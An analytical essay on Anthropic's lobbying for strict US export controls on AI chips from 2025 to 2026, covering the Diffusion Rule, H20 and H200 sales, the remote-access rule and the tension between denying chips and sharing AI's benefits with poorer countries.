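# Anthropic's support for strict export controls on AI chips

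## What are chip export controls, and what has Anthropic asked for?

Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or require the seller to get a licence first. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has been one of the policy's most persistent supporters in the industry. The company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have asked the government to keep the controls, widen them and spend more on enforcing them. Their specific requests have shifted a good deal since the start of 2025, partly because the rules kept changing.

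### The chips and the law

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers connect thousands of them to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data. They need more chips to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Developers call all this processing power "compute". Training speed depends mostly on how fast the chips calculate, while inference depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. A chip can therefore be slow at training but very good at inference, and much of the 2025 dispute over export controls was about a chip of this kind.

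American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the leading chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. US export regulations still apply because they also cover foreign-made goods that depend on American designs, software or machinery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), traced the policy to the first Trump administration, which restricted chipmaking equipment and sales to two Chinese companies, Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC. The rules of October 2022 went much further, and China could no longer legally buy Nvidia's best chips, including the new H100. Nvidia then made the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips to stay under the limits. BIS extended the rules to cover the H800 in October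 2023. Nvidia next designed the H20, which lacked most of the H100's calculating speed but kept a large, fast memory, and began selling it in China in 2024. By the end of that year, a Chinese lab could buy H20s openly, but to use anything better it had to rely on old stock, smuggle chips, or rent time on machines abroad.

### The Diffusion Rule

Smuggling and renting both go through third countries, so a rule that names only China does little about either. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, which covered the whole world. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Tier 1 consisted of 18 close allies, which had almost unrestricted access to chips. Tier 3 consisted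 of countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, which had almost no access. Tier 2 was everyone else, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen.

Each Tier 2 country's imports were capped at the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027. Orders of up to 1,699 H100s needed only a notification to BIS and did not count against the cap. A Tier 2 company could apply for a special status, which required strict security and evidence that it was cutting its supply ties with China. With that status, it could install up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. A company headquartered in the United States could use its general authorisation to build abroad only if it kept at least half of its AI compute at home, at least three quarters in the United States and Tier 1 countries combined, and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. The rule also extended licensing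 to model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, unless the developer had published them.

The caps limited total processing power, so they would allow fewer chips as chips improved. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s have about as much processing power as 22,000 B200s, Nvidia's next chip, or about 13,000 GB300s, the chip after that. CSIS thought the caps were meant to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

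### Anthropic's first requests

Anthropic's campaign began a few days before the rule appeared, when Amodei and Pottinger (2025) addressed the incoming administration in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 6 January 2025. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The two predicted that by 2027 the leading labs' AI would likely outdo Nobel Prize winners in most of science and engineering, and they urged strong export controls alongside development at home.

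Anthropic (2025) made specific requests on 6 March, in response to a call for ideas from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It asked the government to control the H20, which it conceded was worse than the H100 for initial training but excellent at generating text. The newest training methods have a model produce large numbers of attempts and learn from the good ones, so a chip that is good at generating text also helps with training. Anthropic also asked for agreements with governments in countries where smuggling was a high risk, a lower limit on licence-free orders, more money for BIS, and export restrictions on "certain model weights".

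### The comment of April 2025

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is the company's fullest statement on the rule. It is dated 29 April, about two weeks before companies had to start complying on 15 May. Anthropic's first request was that the administration not pause the rule. It asked officials to make any changes while the rule stayed in force, without changing the deadlines.

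It then proposed three changes. A Tier 2 country with good data centre security should be able to move up a tier, or get more chips, by signing an agreement with Washington. Countries at high risk of smuggling should have to sign such an agreement before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The government signing it would have to align its export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. The proposal therefore loosened the rule for some Tier 2 countries and tightened it for others. Unlike the March version, the April text also proposed that the agreements deal with remote access to compute from China as well as smuggled hardware.

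The second change Anthropic asked for was to the licence-free limit, which it rounded to 1,700 H100s, or about $40 million an order. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary published the next day, the company warned that buyers could place repeated orders just under the limit. Smuggling one million H100s this way would take about 588 orders worth some $23.5 billion, each with its own notification to BIS, which seems hard to hide. Smaller numbers look more worrying. Six such orders would match, in number of chips, the cluster of 10,000 older A100s that gave the Chinese lab DeepSeek its early start, and thirty would exceed an entire country's cap without counting against it. Anthropic's concern was therefore reasonable for clusters of a few thousand or tens of thousands of chips, but much less so for China's total supply. It proposed no new figure, leaving that to the officials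 of the interagency End-User Review Committee, who would have to weigh smuggling against ordinary trade.

The remaining change was more money, analysts and monitoring for BIS, which is probably the least contentious thing Anthropic has asked for.

Anthropic argued against a pause because buyers who expect a ban will stockpile. It pointed to China's imports of Dutch chipmaking machines, which rose from $1.7 billion in the first eight months of 2022 to $3.2 billion in the same months of 2023. It also cited the H20 chip, which Chinese firms bought about a million of in 2024 before ordering 1.3 million more, for $16 billion, ahead of the administration's restrictions in April 2025. This is decent evidence that Chinese firms buy ahead of controls, but those machines and H20s went directly and legally to China. The Diffusion Rule mattered mostly for sales to other countries, since China already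 could not legally buy the best chips. The argument against a pause therefore also depends on a good part of the chips bought by third countries reaching China, and for that Anthropic offered individual smuggling cases rather than an estimate of the flow. The rule itself had also given every buyer four months' warning.

Anthropic also had a reason for caps that had little to do with smuggling: it wanted the coming wave of data centres to be built "in America and by American firms". It noted that the US share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and that Chinese firms had come to dominate solar panels and batteries, both of which Americans had first commercialised. It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for the industry to build in the United States and abroad at once, and that cheap power and foreign subsidies would draw construction abroad.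 Within three to five years, America might depend on other countries' data centres for its own needs. Caps on foreign compute would counter this, because a country that wanted large amounts of advanced compute would have to invest in American facilities. By this reasoning, a cap on India or Malaysia would serve its purpose even if no chips leaked to China. This argument is much broader than the one about denying chips to an adversary, and it needs a different defence.

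Anthropic also argued that the benefits of export controls would grow over time, because American chips keep improving while restricted countries are left with older ones. It estimated that by 2027, countries with older chips might pay ten times as much to train a model. As evidence that the existing controls were already working, it noted that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only 14% more than Huawei's 2019 chip. It also cited the research group Epoch AI, which had found that training compute was growing fivefold a year at American labs and threefold at Chinese labs. The Epoch comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Chinese slowdown in those data starts in late 2021, before the broad chip controls of October 2022.

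### Withdrawal, reversals and testimony

The administration turned down the main request. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and told its officials not to enforce it. This was little surprise, because the White House had announced soon after Trump's return that it would undo Biden's chip controls, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*.

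With no rule left to amend, Anthropic dropped the tiers and the 1,700-chip limit from its requests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company and its head of policy at the time, testified before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June. He asked Congress in general terms to keep and strengthen the chip controls, restrict the export of certain model weights and close loopholes, including those in enforcement (Clark, 2025, in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*).

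The administration restricted sales of the H20 to China in April, which Anthropic applauded, but reversed the decision in July. Anthropic objected that month in its response to the White House's AI Action Plan. It granted that Huawei's chips already had more raw computing power than the H20, but said that Huawei could not make enough of them and that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. Anthropic argued that selling the H20 would therefore supply what China could not make itself. Defenders of the sales argued that Chinese firms would otherwise support Huawei. Anthropic replied that Beijing would pursue self-reliance whatever America sold.

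In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the committee that September, Clark (2025) supported the complaint with figures from an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group claimed that the H20 ran models about twice as fast as the Ascend 910C and 20% faster than the H100, which China could not legally buy. If that is right, the rules allowed a chip that was better for inference than the one they banned. It also suggests that the H20 decision mattered far more than the licence-free limit, since Chinese firms had openly bought about a million H20s in a single year. Clark also backed a $303 million budget for BIS, the amount the president had requested.

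The same month, Anthropic extended its terms of service, which already barred users in China, to bar companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based there. Chhabra told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 that this put national security ahead of near-term profit, and asked Congress and the administration to consider similar limits for the whole industry. Such limits would also bind Anthropic's competitors to a restriction that it had so far borne alone.

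In his testimony, Chhabra also asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, with allied countries matching American restrictions and an end to servicing for Chinese factories. He reasoned that a buyer can hoard or smuggle finished chips, while a full set of machines gives a country lasting capacity to make chips and is exceptionally hard to copy. He asked for action on remote access to compute, and complained that Chinese labs were using distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, to free-ride on American research. He also proposed voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, developed with allies. He praised the administration for refusing to sell China Nvidia's then-newest generation of chips, Blackwell, and urged it not to sell the H200 either, an older chip but much stronger than the H20.

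Days later Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the US government takes 25% of the revenue. TechRadar added that only pre-approved customers in China may buy the chips, and that the approval also covers certain AMD chips.

### Requests and rules in 2026

Amodei discussed sales of the H200 chip to China at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him telling an interviewer, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." The remark spread widely, partly because Nvidia is one of Anthropic's largest backers, but it added nothing to the company's requests. Amodei also repeated his argument that America is many years ahead in making chips and should not sell that advantage.

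Meanwhile, Congress had turned to remote access. The export rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese firm could legally train models on restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example. In January the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap. The Senate had not passed it by 14 May, when Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a paper about where the competition with China might stand two years later.

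The paper makes three requests of the government. The first is to close the loopholes involving smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and to raise enforcement budgets. The second is to restrict Chinese labs' access to American models and deter what the company calls distillation attacks, in which labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest a model's answers. To deter these attacks, Anthropic suggests a law stating plainly that the practice is illegal, and easier sharing of intelligence among labs and with the government. The third is to promote the export of American AI, including hardware.

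That last request is slightly at odds with Anthropic's position in April 2025, when it defended caps on foreign compute because they would keep construction in America. Now it wanted American infrastructure spread around the world before Chinese suppliers got there. The positions are compatible if American companies own and run the foreign data centres, and Chhabra had already spoken of American models on American chips "in American data centers". Still, Anthropic's emphasis had moved a long way towards the administration's policy of exporting American technology.

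In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same year, Amodei made the controls part of a larger plan in which a coalition of democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among its members and deny them to adversaries. He called for the American controls to be wider, tighter and better coordinated with allies, and described two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step. In one sentence he would deny the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, and in another only to adversaries. The difference is considerable for countries that are neither members nor adversaries, as most of Tier 2 would be at first.

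Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that on 12 June 2026 the administration issued an export control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive also applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer, but objected that one narrow way around a model's safeguards did not justify a recall. In 2025 the company had asked for export controls on some model weights, which are files that someone can ship or steal, whereas this directive covered the use of a model.

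Pressure on the administration over chips grew during the autumn. Senate Democrats criticised Trump's handling of the controls when he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). In mid-November BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access and, unusually, credited it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, so Anthropic's lobbying is at most part of the explanation. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

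The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out its terms in a note to clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS therefore restricted remote use by controlling the hardware, without waiting for the Senate. It also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries and, citing the risk of diversion, imposed new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the seller reports the transaction. All five had been in Tier 2, so the rule restores part of what Anthropic defended in April 2025, though for a short list of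 countries and without the worldwide caps.

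## Can chips be withheld and benefits still shared with poorer countries?

In October 2024, three months before Anthropic began its campaign for export controls, Amodei described in *Machines of Loving Grace* what he hoped "powerful AI" would do for the world. He uses the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. One chapter of the essay deals with poor countries, and the next proposes denying chips to adversaries. Sharing benefits and withholding chips can be reconciled, but only if "benefits" means something fairly narrow.

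### Amodei's hopes for poor countries

Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei writes that if AI improved life in rich countries while doing little for the rest, it would be "a terrible moral failure". He is most hopeful about health. Centrally planned campaigns eradicated smallpox and have nearly eradicated polio. He expects AI to plan such campaigns better, and to help produce medicines that are easier to deliver, such as a malaria vaccine that works after one dose. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI.

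Amodei's hopes for growth are more speculative. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, and he gives much of the credit to planners who got a few big decisions right, such as favouring exports. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match that. The natural spread of new technology, from better building materials to cheaper energy, might add another 10 percentage points. He calls the total of 20% a year a "dream scenario" and says it will not happen by default.

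Amodei says his dream scenario of 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years. At that rate, the region's income per head would rise from $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, while China's is now around $13,000. Catching up would therefore take the whole decade, and somewhat longer with population growth. He also says that much of the rest of the developing world would pass today's American level. That would be true only of countries that start at about $12,000, such as Malaysia or Mexico. India, which starts below $3,000, would still be under $20,000.

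Amodei himself is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because corruption, weak institutions and other human constraints limit what intelligence can do for an economy. Governments may not want an AI's advice, and he thinks they have a right to refuse it. He also worries that automation could hurt countries that have not yet industrialised. This seems to me his most serious doubt, since the East Asian economies he takes as his precedent grew by selling manufactured goods.

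Very little in this scenario requires a poor country to own AI chips. Its finance ministry could use a model running in another country, and new medicines and materials could arrive through trade, as mobile phones did. So supporting export controls is compatible with wanting rapid growth in Africa. How much poor countries benefit would depend on the terms on which they get the models and the products.

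### The entente strategy

In his chapter on peace and governance, Amodei sees no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so he wants democracies to be ahead when powerful AI arrives. His current best guess at how to do this is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.

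As the carrot, the coalition would offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off agreeing to "give up competing with democracies" in return for all the benefits. Amodei admits that this would take extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance carrot and stick.

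Benefits offered on these terms would not go to everyone, at least not at first. The offer gives a government a reason to join only if joining gets it something it would otherwise lack, so a poor country that preferred to stay neutral between Washington and Beijing would have to receive less than one that joined. In the chapter on poverty, Amodei describes helping poor countries as a moral imperative and does not mention their foreign policy.

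Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to build weapons with it. A neutral government could accept that condition fairly easily because it concerned only how the technology was used, whereas Amodei's condition is political support. He does not say whether it would apply to a malaria vaccine or only to things like advanced models and chips. If everything went well, every country would eventually be included, but he gives no timetable, and people would die if a medicine reached them several years late.

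In a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei wrote that the controls were meant to prevent military dominance, not to deny China "or any other authoritarian country" the benefits of powerful AI in science, medicine and quality of life. "Everyone should be able to benefit from AI," he wrote. The footnote attaches no condition to this, even for China, whereas in his essay three months earlier an adversary had to stop competing first.

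### Chips, models and medicines

The footnote makes sense if countries can benefit from AI in different ways. A country can own chips and use them to train models or run any open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). Its people can use someone else's model over the internet, which takes only a connection and some money. They can also receive things AI helps to make, such as a drug or a better variety of wheat, without using AI themselves.

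Chips, hosted AI models and drugs differ in how easily a government could put them to military use and how easily someone else could take them away. Chips can be used for almost anything, and a foreign supplier cannot easily switch them off once they are installed. A supplier can cut off access to a model it hosts at any moment. A drug has little military value and is hard to take away once a country can make it. Who gets it then depends on patents, prices and the state of local clinics.

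Amodei's promise is easier to keep for drugs and wheat than for models, because a model that can help a chemist find a medicine may also help one make a weapon. Anthropic's terms of service exclude users in China and Chinese-owned companies everywhere. So although the footnote says that China should share in the benefits to science, Anthropic does not let scientists in China use its models for their research. They can use Chinese models or wait for the products of other people's research.

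The ownership ban can also affect people in poor countries. Transsion, based in Shenzhen, sells roughly half of Africa's smartphones, and its African subsidiaries could not build Claude into them. An African company with local owners could still build Claude into its phones, so the harm is modest, though Transsion's customers had no say in who owns the company.

### What could Kenya have bought?

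The Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Anthropic defended, is a good test of the distinction because it limited chips for most of the world but left the use of models largely open. Kenya, a lower-middle-income country in Tier 2, is the example here. The quantities below come from the White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The costs are scaled up from Anthropic's estimate of $40 million for 1,700 H100s and exclude buildings and power.

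| Route | What Kenya could get | Main condition | Anthropic's proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 H100s an order ($40 million), outside the cap | Notification, but no licence | A lower limit, with no figure given |
| Country cap | About 50,000 H100s through 2027 ($1.2 billion) | Licences | None |
| Agreement with Washington | About 100,000 H100s ($2.4 billion) | Kenya aligns its export controls, clean energy and technology security policies with America's | Possibly more chips, or a move up a tier |
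| Approved Kenyan company | Up to 320,000 H100s ($7.5 billion), outside the cap | Strict security | None |
| Approved American company building in Kenya | Up to 7% of the company's worldwide AI compute, outside the cap | Strict security | For more than 50,000 chips, a prior agreement with Washington if Kenya were a high smuggling risk |

The cap would probably have made no difference to Kenya. Buying 50,000 H100s would cost about 1% of the country's annual GDP, not including the building to house them. A Kenyan company that mostly wanted to run models could also have bought H20s. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), chips below the control threshold, including the H20, did not count against the cap.

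Larger countries had more reason to complain, because the cap was the same for every Tier 2 country whatever its population. It allowed Switzerland one H100 for every 180 people and India one for every 28,000. An Indian company could avoid the cap by gaining approved status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists the requirements, which include protecting chips and data to "FedRAMP High", the strictest level of the American government's standard for cloud services. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that applicants had to promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. These requirements are defensible, but a new company in a poor country would find the security rules much harder to meet than Microsoft would.

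The last row of the table shows how much depended on who owned the chips. An American company could put far more than 50,000 chips in Kenya, and Kenyans could use them, but the company would set the terms. This is the main complaint in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, published by Brookings, a Washington think tank. The paper argued that the rule subjected about 150 countries to an "artificial scarcity" of chips and then let a few American companies ration them, mostly to buyers in a few of those countries.

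The tiers also did not match Amodei's coalition of democracies. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 favoured allies as countries that had explicitly aligned with Washington's policy on China, especially on export controls. India, the world's largest democracy, was in Tier 2 alongside Saudi Arabia. *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from the Indian defence institute IDSA, similarly points out that Singapore, a trusted American partner, shared a tier with Yemen. The arms-embargoed countries in Tier 3 included some of the world's poorest, such as Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, none of which is a competitor in AI.

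Anthropic's proposals would have changed little for Kenya. Its request to lower the limit under which small orders need no licence would have affected ordinary buyers most directly. The White House had said that the great majority of chip orders fell under the existing limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. How many of these would have needed a licence depends on the new limit. A limit of 500 chips would still allow an order worth nearly $12 million, which is more than most African universities could spend, but a limit of 50 would be a real inconvenience. The option of an agreement was more generous, but it was most useful to countries that could afford more than 50,000 chips.

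In its April 2025 comment, Anthropic expected countries that wanted large-scale compute to invest in American infrastructure. Poor countries such as Kenya can't afford to do that, as Abu Dhabi can, so in effect they would have no large-scale compute of their own.

The comment doesn't mention benefits to poorer countries. Anthropic cites *Machines of Loving Grace* on AI's promise in healthcare and economic development, but expects "American society" to enjoy this over the following five to ten years. This is weak evidence of Anthropic's wider views, since it was writing to an American agency about American security. Still, its requests on chips were detailed enough to discuss a threshold of 1,700, and it made no comparable request for sharing the benefits.

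### Dependence on America, or on China

A defender of the caps can reply that few poor countries need their own frontier compute. Chips lose value quickly, and a government that spends $1.2 billion on them can't spend that money on schools or electricity. Renting a model is much cheaper, and the customer gets the next model without buying new hardware. I find this fairly convincing for Kenya, but less so for India or Brazil, which have the engineers to build their own models and would lose some of the experience of doing so. Renting is also a good substitute only if the supplier is reliable.

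In June 2026 Anthropic could not supply Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, because an American order barred them from using the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access too because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

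Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed. A small group of American cybersecurity firms had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before the restrictions were lifted.

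Anthropic opposed the order, so it would be unfair to blame the company for it. The damage was also limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available, and a Kenyan clinic using an older Claude would have noticed nothing. But the order shows that customers abroad depend on the US government as well as on Anthropic. That would remain true under the arrangement Anthropic prefers, in which the government can block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in a law that foreign users have no vote on.

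Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* treats the suspension as that threat come true. It also cites an earlier case in a developing country, Venezuela, where Adobe suspended its services in October 2019, including the ability to open PDF documents, after an executive order from Trump. The council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software is unlikely but a real risk.

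The order strengthened the case for self-reliance in India. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, about $5 billion, and calls to embrace open-source and Chinese models. These were only proposals, and they followed a restriction on models, not chips. Still, they fit the prediction by critics of the controls that countries unable to count on American technology will look for something else. Chips alone would not have solved India's problem, since nobody outside Anthropic can run Fable 5 on their own machines. India would also need a model that no foreign company can withdraw, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

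Anthropic's *2028* paper imagines two futures. In one, Huawei and Alibaba data centres have spread around the world, especially in the cheaper markets of the Global South. They run on older chips and offer models that Anthropic describes as second-tier, "but cheaper and still effective". China can export those older chips because it meets its needs at home with American ones, which it has bought under licence, smuggled in or rented abroad. By this reasoning, tighter controls on China would keep Chinese chips in China and leave fewer for countries such as Kenya or Indonesia to buy. This is a decent answer to the claim that controls push poorer countries towards Chinese suppliers, since those suppliers may not have much to sell, but it also means that poorer countries would lose a cheap option.

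Anthropic objects that those data centres would give the Chinese Communist Party "significant influence" over the countries that use them. I think this is right, and the same reasoning applies to American data centres. One can reasonably prefer American influence, given China's record of censorship and surveillance. But a government that worries about dependence would want both suppliers competing for its business, while Anthropic wants to lock in American infrastructure now so that China cannot gain a foothold. Exporting American AI, as Anthropic urges, would help poor countries most while that competition lasts, because American companies would have to offer good prices to win their business. The paper does not propose a way to make American AI cheaper for them.

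### What has Anthropic done for poorer countries?

Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that Claude use was generally much higher in richer countries. The report compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of that population, India's was about 0.27 times, and Nigeria's was 0.2 times.

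Some programmes are meant to change this. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a partnership with Rwanda's government and ALX, an African training company, to offer a Claude-based tutor to hundreds of thousands of learners across the continent and train up to 2,000 Rwandan teachers. These figures describe the plan and don't measure how much anyone has learned. Commercial deals may spread Claude further. Anthropic's partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, will provide it to 50,000 of Tata's employees in 56 countries, although well-paid software engineers are not among the poor people Amodei wrote about.

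Caps on chip exports cannot explain why Nigerians use Claude so little, because the caps never came into force and Nigerians use Claude through data centres in other countries. Subscription prices, poor internet connections and a shortage of office jobs are more likely reasons, and removing every export control would not change them.

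## Why does Anthropic think chips decide who leads in AI?

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and seemed to have cost far less. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and many people concluded that advanced chips mattered less than US policymakers had thought. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued instead that cheaper training makes export controls more important. Anthropic's later papers build on the same reasoning.

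### Why cheaper training leads to more spending

The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers train them with more compute. In Amodei's invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. The general pattern is well supported, and Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document it, when they worked at OpenAI.

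Developers also keep finding ways to get the same quality from less compute. Amodei calls these improvements "compute multipliers". A 2x multiplier, for example, halves the cost of a given model. He says every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms were cutting costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. In 2025 he guessed the total reduction was about 4x a year.

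A company that finds a 10x multiplier could solve 60% of the tasks for $10 million and save the other $90 million. Amodei expects it to keep spending $100 million or more because a better model is so valuable. On his illustrative curve, that model would solve 80% of the tasks. This fairly describes how AI companies behaved up to 2025, but it would stop being true if better models no longer earned back their cost.

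The same curve explains why DeepSeek's efficiency did not worry him much. He expected American labs to adopt DeepSeek's innovations soon. If both sides become ten times more efficient, a lab with ten times its rival's compute is still 20 points ahead.

Timing had a lot to do with R1's success. In 2024, labs began adding a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. They were still spending so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. Amodei predicted that these companies would no longer be able to compete as the cost rose to hundreds of millions of dollars.

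### Was DeepSeek-V3 unusually cheap?

R1 was built on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, whose reported training cost was $5.576 million. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the House science committee that this figure is the price of 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 an hour. It covers only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it.

Amodei took the figure at face value and compared it with the cost of Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he put at "a few $10M's". If costs fall 4x a year, a model as good as last year's should cost a quarter as much. He also judged that V3 was about 2x behind the American models on the curve, meaning that American developers could have matched it with half the compute they used. Multiplying the two gives 8x, so V3 would have been on trend if it cost one eighth as much to train as the American models.

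This allows for a full year of falling costs, although Amodei says elsewhere in the essay that the comparable American models were 7 to 10 months older. Over that time costs would fall by 2.2x to 3.2x, and V3 should have been 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper. V3 was therefore on trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million, which fits his description, but ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost $50 million. These figures support his claim that V3 was no great break with the past, but not his stronger claim that it was probably behind the trend. Outsiders could not check either claim, because the 4x and the 2x were his own estimates and he did not disclose what Sonnet cost.

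DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that the major American labs had only two or three times as many. Allen agreed that DeepSeek had not shown that labs can do without large numbers of advanced chips, though he saw some merit in the claim that its efficiency showed the controls were failing to restrain China. The American think tank IFP quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

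### From millions of chips to one bloc or two

Amodei's case for export controls then depends on four premises:

1. **Powerful AI will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.** This is a forecast. It extends the scaling curve well beyond any model that existed in January 2025.
2. **Several American companies will have that many chips.** This is also a forecast, though a safer one, since American companies design the chips and had the money to buy them.
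3. **China will not be able to make enough good chips of its own in time.** Amodei had evidence for the present: Huawei's chips were much less capable than Nvidia's, and there was no notable cluster of them outside China. That this would still be so in 2027 was a forecast.
4. **China can smuggle tens of thousands of chips but not millions.** This is a judgement about scale. Amodei thinks a country can hide $1 billion of trade, but would find it hard to hide $10 billion.

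If all four are true, well-enforced controls decide whether China gets powerful AI at about the same time as America. If it does, the world would be what Amodei calls "bipolar". He fears that China would then put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take the lead in everything. If China can't get the chips, the world would be "unipolar" for a time, with only America and its allies having such models. Since AI can help build better AI, he thinks this temporary lead might become lasting.

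The fourth premise leaves a wide gap between 50,000 chips and several million. Anthropic later cited a criminal case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That single alleged scheme involved more than twice the value of DeepSeek's reported stock, but only about an eighth of what a million chips would cost at the same price per chip. The premise still holds, but by a smaller margin than the essay suggests. The essay also doesn't address renting chips abroad, which requires no smuggling.

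Theft is a bigger problem for the argument, because someone who steals a finished model needs chips only to run it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy models or trade secrets overnight, and says the leading labs are not on course to protect themselves against a state. A chip shortage would still limit how many copies China could run, but computer security would then do more than chips to determine who has powerful AI.

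### How large a lead could chips give?

Anthropic restated the case in its May 2026 paper, *2028*. The paper says that American models are "at least several months" ahead and that closing the loopholes might extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. It also cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

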